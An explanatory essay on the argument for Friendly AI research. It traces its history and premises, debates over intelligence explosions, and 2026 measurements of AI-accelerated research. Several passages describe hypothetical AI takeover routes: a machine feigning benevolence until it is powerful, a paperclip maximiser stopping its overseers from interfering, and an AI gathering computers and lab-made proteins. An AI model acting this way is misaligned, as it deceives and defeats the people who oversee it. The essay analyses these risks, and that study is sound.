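# The Case for Friendly AI Research: A Superhuman, Alien AI with Unfriendly Goals

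## The argument and where it came from

Friendly AI research tries to work out, before anyone builds a machine more intelligent than people, how to give such a machine goals that are reliably good for humanity. The case for starting early took shape mainly between 2001 and 2012. It came chiefly from the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a handful of people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity that Yudkowsky had founded. They held that a machine could become powerful enough to defeat humanity, that its mind would by default be unlike ours, and that its goals would then conflict with our survival. They concluded that people should learn beforehand how to build a friendly one.

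### The terms

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) limited the argument to artificial intelligence (AI) systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, with no upper limit on how advanced they could be. The argument does not cover a program that only plays chess.

A *goal*, in this usage, is an outcome towards which a system steers events, whether or not the system has feelings or desires. Yudkowsky explained the idea in his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), an Oxford University Press book on dangers to humanity as a whole. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know, you cannot predict the turns, but you can confidently predict where the car will end up. Yudkowsky called a system an *optimisation process* if it reliably steers events into a small set of outcomes out of very many possible ones. Human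 planners are optimisation processes, and so is natural selection, even though it has no mind.

Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) note in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, that the definition deliberately leaves open how anyone would build one. These fields include persuasion and long-term strategy as well as mathematics, but Yudkowsky complained that readers tend to picture only mathematics.

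*Friendly AI* can mean either the techniques for building a machine with chosen motives or the machine that results. Yudkowsky capitalized the F to distinguish the term from the everyday word. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) defined the machine as an AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while it improves itself. An *unfriendly AI* is one whose goals would ruin or kill humanity if it could carry them out, whether or not it bears anyone ill will.

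Bostrom also defines an *existential catastrophe* as one that either extinguishes intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroys a substantial part of its potential. A disaster that left people alive would still count if it permanently ruled out most of what they might have become.

### Five premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. *Power.* People may build an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity.
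2. *Difference.* By default, its motives would not be human.
3. *Conflict.* An AI with such motives would act against our survival.
4. *Stakes.* The loss would be permanent and enormous.
5. *Research.* Research begun now can make a good outcome likelier than the alternatives would.

Therefore friendly AI research deserves support now.

Someone who accepts the claims about power, difference and conflict has accepted that there is a danger, but not yet any conclusion about what to do. The argument needs the stakes premise because engineers often learn to manage dangers from early failures, as they have with bridges, and that method would not work here. If the first failure ends humanity, nobody will be left to learn from it. The size of the loss also explains why the word "may" is enough in the power premise. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that nobody could be very confident of human-level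 AI within the next few decades, but they thought the stakes, together with the uncertainty about dates, were reason enough to plan for it.

Even a permanent and enormous loss would not by itself justify research, because a reader could grant the first four premises and still think that nothing anyone does today would help, or that another remedy would help more. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested that the world regulate and restrict such technologies. The Singularity Institute answered that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and such an advantage over competitors. Whether or not that answer is right, it shows why the research premise has to claim that research would do better than a ban or waiting. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded one advantage of waiting, which is that learning how to reduce the risk will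 get easier as advanced AI comes closer. They therefore recommended starting with the work whose benefits would compound over time.

The conclusion depends on the words "by default" in the difference premise, because if every possible AI had to be hostile, research could not find a friendly one. Yudkowsky thought possible minds vary so much that no prediction about "AIs" in general is worth much, whether it has them attacking with robot armies or curing cancer. He wanted researchers to pick out one particular optimisation process whose good effects someone could legitimately vouch for. On this view, machines could want almost anything, which is why a careless builder will probably get something bad and why a careful one might get something good.

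Shorter versions of the argument tend to conclude only that such an AI would be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in 2012 that if a self-improving AI became so powerful that we could not stop it from achieving its goals, and those goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous. Burden and colleagues summarize the literature up to 2014 in three steps: sudden progress produces a superintelligent AI able to dominate the world; almost any goal it might have would lead to an existential catastrophe; so building it will lead to one unless we design it very carefully. That conclusion would equally support never building the AI. Their version also requires progress to come in a sudden jump, which the power premise does not, though they think the case can be made without one.

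### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to argue that we should not build the machine simply because it could destroy us. His 2008 chapter calls this kind of mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. In his example, someone reasons that more intelligence lets you make bigger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes as big as cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether the superintelligence would have any motive to make them.

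Yudkowsky found that three familiar forecasts rely on the same unstated clause, "and the AI would decide to do so". The first is the quick argument just given. The second is its optimistic counterpart, that a powerful AI could develop medicines to save millions of lives, so we should build it. The third is that AI will become cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, including art and music, leaving people with nothing to do except starve or watch television. None of these conclusions follows without the clause, which nobody has defended.

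The philosopher Colin Allen took this to mean that anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome commits the fallacy. His reply was printed with Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later chapter on the same themes. If Allen were right, Yudkowsky's objection would also defeat his own case for friendly AI research, which predicts disaster. But Yudkowsky said only that the three forecasts commit the fallacy when made without supporting argument. A prediction of disaster is legitimate if it comes with reasons to think the machine would cause it.

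The difference and conflict premises are both needed to supply those reasons. The difference premise, that an AI's motives would not be human, rules out the guess that a very intelligent machine would care about us as a decent person does. It also rules out the guess, familiar from films, that the machine would come to hate its masters. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction because resentment of low status is a primate trait. But a machine with nonhuman motives might still want something harmless to us, so the conflict premise needs its own support. Yudkowsky and colleagues supported it by pointing to competition for resources. People need energy and materials to stay alive, and a powerful machine may have other uses for those resources.

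Yudkowsky also accused his critics of the fallacy. Many people told him that friendly AI was impossible because a sufficiently powerful machine could rewrite its own code and break any constraint its builders had put there. He replied that a machine able to change its motives would not necessarily have a motive to do so. For example, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. This answers the objection as stated, but as Yudkowsky himself pointed out, a machine trying to preserve its goals could still damage them by mistake while editing its code.

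He also cautioned that his own division of a system into capability and motive is useful but anthropomorphic. People know the difference from their own experience, but an optimisation process may have no separate part that does the wanting. Even so, a forecaster has to know where the system is steering as well as how strongly, however it works inside.

### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The oldest part of the argument is the idea of runaway growth, which came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that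 people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers on friendly AI worked mostly on that condition. Good himself put more emphasis on building the machine early, and his abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on doing so.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Those thirty years ended in 2023 with no such machine in existence, but the questions he raised in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) are still relevant. In the essay's abstract, he asks whether people can avoid such progress and, if they cannot, whether they can guide events so as to survive. He counted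 the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. The astronomer Martin Rees was sceptical, placing Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or past it. Burden and colleagues call this scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build an advanced AI, which he expected to do enormous good. He later came to see AI primarily as a danger, and the institute turned from building it to working out how to make it safe. Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when this happened. *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design manual from June 2001, dates from the years in between. Yudkowsky still meant to build the AI, but the manual already states that success and failure could each have unlimited consequences, and that the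 future of humanity is at stake. It also requires that no solution depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution might work well for a while and would then fail completely. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so the manual is better evidence of how the argument began than of what he came to believe.

The 2001 manual explained "friendly" as outward behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly. By 2010 the institute was defining it by the machine's motivations, which suits this argument better. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because its makers would destroy it if it showed its aims too soon. Observers who judged by behaviour alone could not tell such a machine from a friendly one until it was too late.

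In 2003 Bostrom published "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the Singularity Institute later recommended as an overview of the ethical problems of creating a superintelligence. It contains the best-known illustration of the conflict premise, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. In Burden and colleagues' version, the machine works out that it could make more paperclips by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make artificial agents behave ethically, developed in the same period but focused mostly on weaker machines.

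Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter brought the argument into a university press volume. It opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly if you know that you don't know, and that the danger comes from builders who are vaguely sure the machine will turn out well. He also feared that AI researchers at large would neglect the problem, so that the tools for making a powerful AI friendly wouldn't exist when someone could finally build one. This is an early form of the research premise. But he also wrote that AI might be the solution to other existential risks, and that people who underrate its power could overlook their best hope of survival.

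The institute's summary of 2010 runs to only a few pages, and all five premises appear in it. It says that superintelligent AIs could alter their environment radically, traces the danger to indifference, not malice, and presents the values of future civilisations as the thing to be won or lost. It then proposes four kinds of work:

- the theory of programs that modify themselves and keep their goals
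- the safe emulation of human brains in software
- models of how AI and its risks might develop
- better institutions for forecasting and for international cooperation

Only the first of these is Friendly AI in the strict sense, so even its main sponsor did not propose to rely on it alone.

### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Its vocabulary also changed that decade. Its researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein later wrote a technical agenda whose title included the phrase "aligning machine intelligence with human interests", and *alignment* is now the usual word for making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value.

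"Aligned" and "friendly" do not mean quite the same thing. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition applies to any AI system, including those already in use. Yudkowsky's term was for machines that plan in the real world and might far surpass humans, and it specified that they should benefit humanity. An AI that faithfully did whatever a dictator wanted would be aligned with the dictator, but it would also be unfriendly if he wanted to ruin everyone else.

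## Could an AI become powerful enough to defeat humanity?

In this argument, power means the ability to get one's way against organised resistance from governments, armies and companies that know roughly what they are facing and cooperate to stop it. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has no power of this kind, since anyone can switch it off. A high score in an examination is not this kind of power either, even if the examination covers law, medicine and physics. To defeat humanity, a machine would have to turn its knowledge into money, computers, weapons or human helpers, and keep them after its opponents had noticed. It would not have to do this alone, because a large population of AIs working together would be as dangerous as a single one.

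In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is the source of such power. He had in mind the difference between humans and other animals. Early humans had no claws or armour, and nobody who judged species by such assets would have expected them to end up driving tanks. Yudkowsky argued that people miss this because they compare a brilliant professor with a chief executive, see that the executive has more money and influence, and decide that intelligence matters less than charm or nerve. But charm and nerve also come from the brain, and the professor and the executive are almost the same when compared with other animals.

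This comparison only partly supports the premise. Humans took many thousands of years to build their tools and institutions, and a single person alone in a forest is not much of a threat. An AI would have a head start, since it can learn from what people have written. But other animals never organised against us, and they had nothing like our intelligence. Nobody knows how far ahead a machine would have to be to defeat opponents who are intelligent and able to organise. Defenders of the premise have therefore tried to show that the gap could become very large, and have described two ways this could happen.

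### The intelligence explosion

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better successor. Whether the total improvement grows without limit depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose the first round yields one unit of improvement, and each later round yields r times the gain of the round before. The total is then 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) and never exceeds it.

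| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

If a machine's first round of self-improvement gains 1 unit, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before, the total gain depends on r. At 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 units, however many rounds there are. At 0.9, the limit is 10. At 1 or more there is no limit, although at exactly 1 the machine gains the same amount each round, so its growth doesn't accelerate. Two people who estimate r at 0.9 and 1.1 may therefore agree about nearly everything in computer science and still expect very different futures.

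The series does not show how long each round takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated why this matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this and could increase the reaction in careful steps. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same with it, though he did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

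Yudkowsky sketched three possible outcomes, depending on the multiplication factor. A factor well below 1 leads to a "fizzle", in which each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, the easy discoveries run out, and life goes on much as before. A factor slightly above 1 leads to a "combustion", in which AIs gradually do more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but people have some time to react. A factor far above 1 leads to the explosion. Yudkowsky's main reason for taking the explosion seriously was that human progress has never included improvements to the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers and used the gains to make further progress, but they could not speed up their own neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own intelligence.

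Yudkowsky's story of an intelligence explosion also describes how an AI might turn intelligence into physical power. The AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build tiny factories of its own. Yudkowsky warned that any such concrete story depends on many extra assumptions. One step has since come true, though not as he described it. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to predict the structure of most proteins without gaining power over anyone.

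In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models how fast self-improvement could go in a whole research system, including its people and computers. He divides how much an improvement raises later research productivity by how much harder further progress becomes. If this ratio is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, but by no more than that ratio per cycle. If the ratio is 2 and it takes six months to build and test a successor, the effect of an improvement doubles every six months at most, however many computers the laboratory buys. In his model, an explosion can also end by itself, possibly well short of superintelligence, because the remaining problems get harder and the ratio falls back below 1.

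### Many fast copies

The second route does not require a machine more intelligent than a good human researcher. Training an AI is expensive, but once it is trained, anyone with the necessary computers can run more copies. If 100,000 copies each worked at ten times human speed, together they would do a million researcher-years of work a year. A project that would take a hundred people ten years would take the copies about nine hours, if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

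In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If only nine-tenths of a process can be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if those nine-tenths take no time at all. For example, copies of a biologist cannot make cells divide sooner. There may also be little left for the copies to discover. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann get only logarithmically more done than one of them.

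Even so, this route is less demanding than the explosion. It requires an AI that can do a researcher's job, enough computers, and work that many researchers can share. The copies could also do work other than research, such as running companies, writing software or talking to millions of people at once, which is closer to what a contest with humanity would involve.

### Would one project pull ahead?

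Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that machines could transform the economy. He modelled a world in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, and concluded that its economy would double in size within months. But he doubted that a small project could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take over. He debated this with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

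Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to stay hidden until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, and by his count at most three bursts of such improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

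Hanson then gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If this holds for AI, a small team of AIs has no better prospect of taking over than Engelbart had.

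Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse helped the team a little, but it did not make them any cleverer, and most of what they produced did not make them better at producing more. He called the missing property "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and thought it explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why one success should help AIs achieve the next more than it helps human teams.

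The disagreement matters here because it affects whether people could resist a hostile AI. If progress is gradual and many groups share it, an AI that turned on people would face opponents with AIs nearly as good as itself. Hanson listed conditions that make this likelier, such as shared standards and information that leaks between competitors. He noted that the winners in the transitions to farming and industry were much less dominant than the first forms of life had been, which he attributed mainly to leakier information. But shared progress protects people only if some of the AIs are on their side, and it isn't necessarily slow. In an extension of his model, Burtsev shows that several laboratories can set off runaway growth together when none of them could do so alone. If each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's, growth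 would die out in either one alone, but the pair has a ratio of 1.1. So even if Hanson is right about UberTool, people could still face machines far more capable than they are.

### The case against explosive growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He notes that on one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and reaches infinity at eighteen. Even a sustained doubling every two years would take twenty years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. Rapid growth also often stops. In 1960, extrapolating world population growth with a well-known model gave an infinite population by 2026.

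Thorstad's central reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. The remaining problems are harder, so having machines do the research will not remove the difficulty. Thorstad adds that chips are approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars.

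Thorstad also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has brought only a linear rise in ratings. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer when the average person could not. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made.

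Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Chips kept improving for more than forty years while research productivity fell, because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad thinks that is unsustainable, and he may be right about human researchers. But the argument for an explosion is that AI would supply the extra researchers, so the research effort would grow along with its results. The fishing analogy alone does not settle whether this growth would outpace diminishing returns. The chess figures also depend on the scale. On the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The odds seem the better measure of who would defeat whom.

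Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than the power premise requires. He allows that diminishing returns may not be severe for research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The premise requires machines that can beat organised people, and nobody has shown that this takes an intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. His argument is strong against the most dramatic version of the intelligence explosion but weaker against a large population of fast copies, where the bottlenecks are the main difficulty.

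Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the reasoning behind such forecasts in "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" (2017). He noted that the memory of a 400-dollar iPod doubled repeatedly up to 2007. Extending that trend for ten more years would have predicted 160,000 gigabytes, but the doubling stopped because people had no use for more memory. He also warned against inferring competence from performance. A person who can caption a photograph of a Frisbee game presumably knows what a Frisbee is for, but a program that can do the same may not. These are good reasons to distrust a confident date. They are weaker objections to the premise that people *may* build such a machine, since a forecaster who reasons badly can be wrong in either direction.

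### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton University, raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. But they argue that people have used technology to increase their power for thousands of years, and that AI is another such technology. An AI should therefore be compared with people who have AI tools, who would be harder to surpass than people without them.

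They also deny that a capable system automatically becomes powerful, because people decide what to connect it to. Its owners can restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous equipment. They expect the whole process to take decades. Someone has to invent a method, someone else has to turn it into a product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it, which they do slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

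There is evidence that AI is affecting the economy slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. However, the paper also explains why an acceleration in AI progress need not wait for the rest of the economy. It distinguishes narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI, from broad ones, which are useful for everything else. The feedback loop that speeds up AI research depends only on narrow capabilities, so a laboratory could repeat it many times while most firms were still deciding whether to adopt AI.

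Slow adoption would limit an AI that had only the access its owners meant to give it, but it would do less to limit one that could take access for itself. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance therefore depends on whether the controls would hold and whether competing companies would keep them in place.

### What the measurements show

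Nobody can directly test whether an AI would defeat humanity, so the evidence concerns abilities that would help it do so. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's *time horizon*, had been doubling about every four months when the measure reached its limit. A test cannot show where a model starts to fail if the model completes nearly every task. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

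METR then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in their full title that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reported that judgement was weaker. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Outmanoeuvring a government seems more like the tasks on which the models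 did badly, because the result can't be checked automatically and a failed attempt may not be repeatable.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's curve with data OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal use of AI, and finds that models managed much shorter tasks in real work than in the tests. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had the best-documented acceleration but had not published comparable figures.

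The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI models can take over a simulated corporate network, which requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. The model did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. However, the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test therefore measures an ability that would matter in a struggle with people, but not how well a model could use it against people who resist.

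### Is AI already speeding up AI?

According to the explosion argument, AI research will speed up as AIs do more of it, and by 2026 companies were measuring this. Anthropic, rating the work with help from its own models, estimated that Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Cunningham and colleagues list other Anthropic figures. The lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

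Yet none of this had clearly doubled the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up progress considerably, but less than twofold. The confidential version was less definite, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

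METR published its own estimate in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

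That figure is less certain than the interval suggests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

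Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026). If competitors could use the details that way, this supports Hanson's view in the 2008 debate that knowledge spreads easily once it is out. The other side can point out that Anthropic was keeping its methods to itself, much as UberTool had planned to do, and that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, as The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

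### Can the loop sustain itself?

A company can double its pace without starting an explosion. For that, the improvements would have to keep speeding up progress even if nobody added more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product of three numbers, which must come to more than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

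The product plays much the same role as r in the series. Each of the three numbers is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The paper puts the first at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. It estimates the third at 6.5 from the relation between a model's score on the Epoch index and the computing power used to train it. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

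They had almost no direct evidence for that middle number, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. The authors think this is very likely an exaggeration, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point. The product is about 0.6, so they judge that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

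By the same arithmetic, a gain of about ninefold over those 16 points would have reached the threshold. In October, Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but this does not show that the loop has passed 1. METR treated the answers, which came largely from informal polls, as very weak evidence. Faster engineers do not speed up the whole company in proportion, since experiments still need computers and time. The newest models presumably also score more than 16 points above the starting model, which raises the gain required. METR's doubling does not settle the matter either. Burtsev stresses that rapid progress can occur below the threshold, and that a system that has just crossed it may look ordinary at first.

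Some evidence suggests that AI research agents soon run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can pick only the apples on the lower branches. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1 per cent took them around 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models were each given up to $10,000 to spend and a version that people had already improved many times. They made only small gains.

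METR's assessors at Anthropic saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but they had little confidence in this view and had changed their minds several times. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill reviewed the possible bottlenecks and found overwhelming evidence for none of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

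## Would its mind be alien to ours?

Tests of ability do not measure what a superintelligence would want. According to the difference premise, its motives would by default not be human. The premise is only about motives, since a superintelligence might think by strange methods, as a pocket calculator does sums in a way no person does, and still care about the same things as people.

People who argue about alien minds often run three claims together:

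- *Possible*: a mind could be highly intelligent and have motives utterly unlike ours.
- *Majority*: most possible minds have motives of this kind.
- *Produced*: developers would in fact build such a mind unless they took special care.

Only the claim about what developers would produce supports the difference premise. Most possible arrangements of ten thousand bricks are heaps, but to predict what a bricklayer will build, you need to know how bricklayers work.

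### Why people are alike

Yudkowsky began by asking why human minds resemble one another so closely. In a draft of his 2008 chapter, he imagines an adaptation with ten necessary parts, each of which depends on a different gene (Yudkowsky 2006). If half the population has each gene, and people inherit the genes independently, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or one in 1,024, have the whole adaptation. A gene that is useful only alongside the other nine then gives almost nobody an advantage, so natural selection will not favour it. Selection can favour a new part only when the parts it depends on are already common. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually, as wings are among robins, though details such as the smoothness of their feathers can vary.

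Yudkowsky applied this argument to the brain. In every known culture, people feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. The argument covers only complex machinery, so people can still differ in traits that a few genes can increase or decrease, such as height. But an AI does not come from the human gene pool, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to have our emotions.

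Yudkowsky pictured *mind design space*, the set of all possible minds, as a map. Humans fill a tiny circle in one corner, all biological life fills a slightly larger one, and the rest of the map is for other possible minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the same point by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us only because we judge them by the human range. Someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Bostrom added that an AI could be stranger than a creature from another planet. The creature would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, while an AI need not care about any of these.

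The space of possible minds is also very large. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. That allows two to the trillionth power possible designs, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one such mind exists has as many chances to be true. This is why he distrusted predictions about "AIs" in general.

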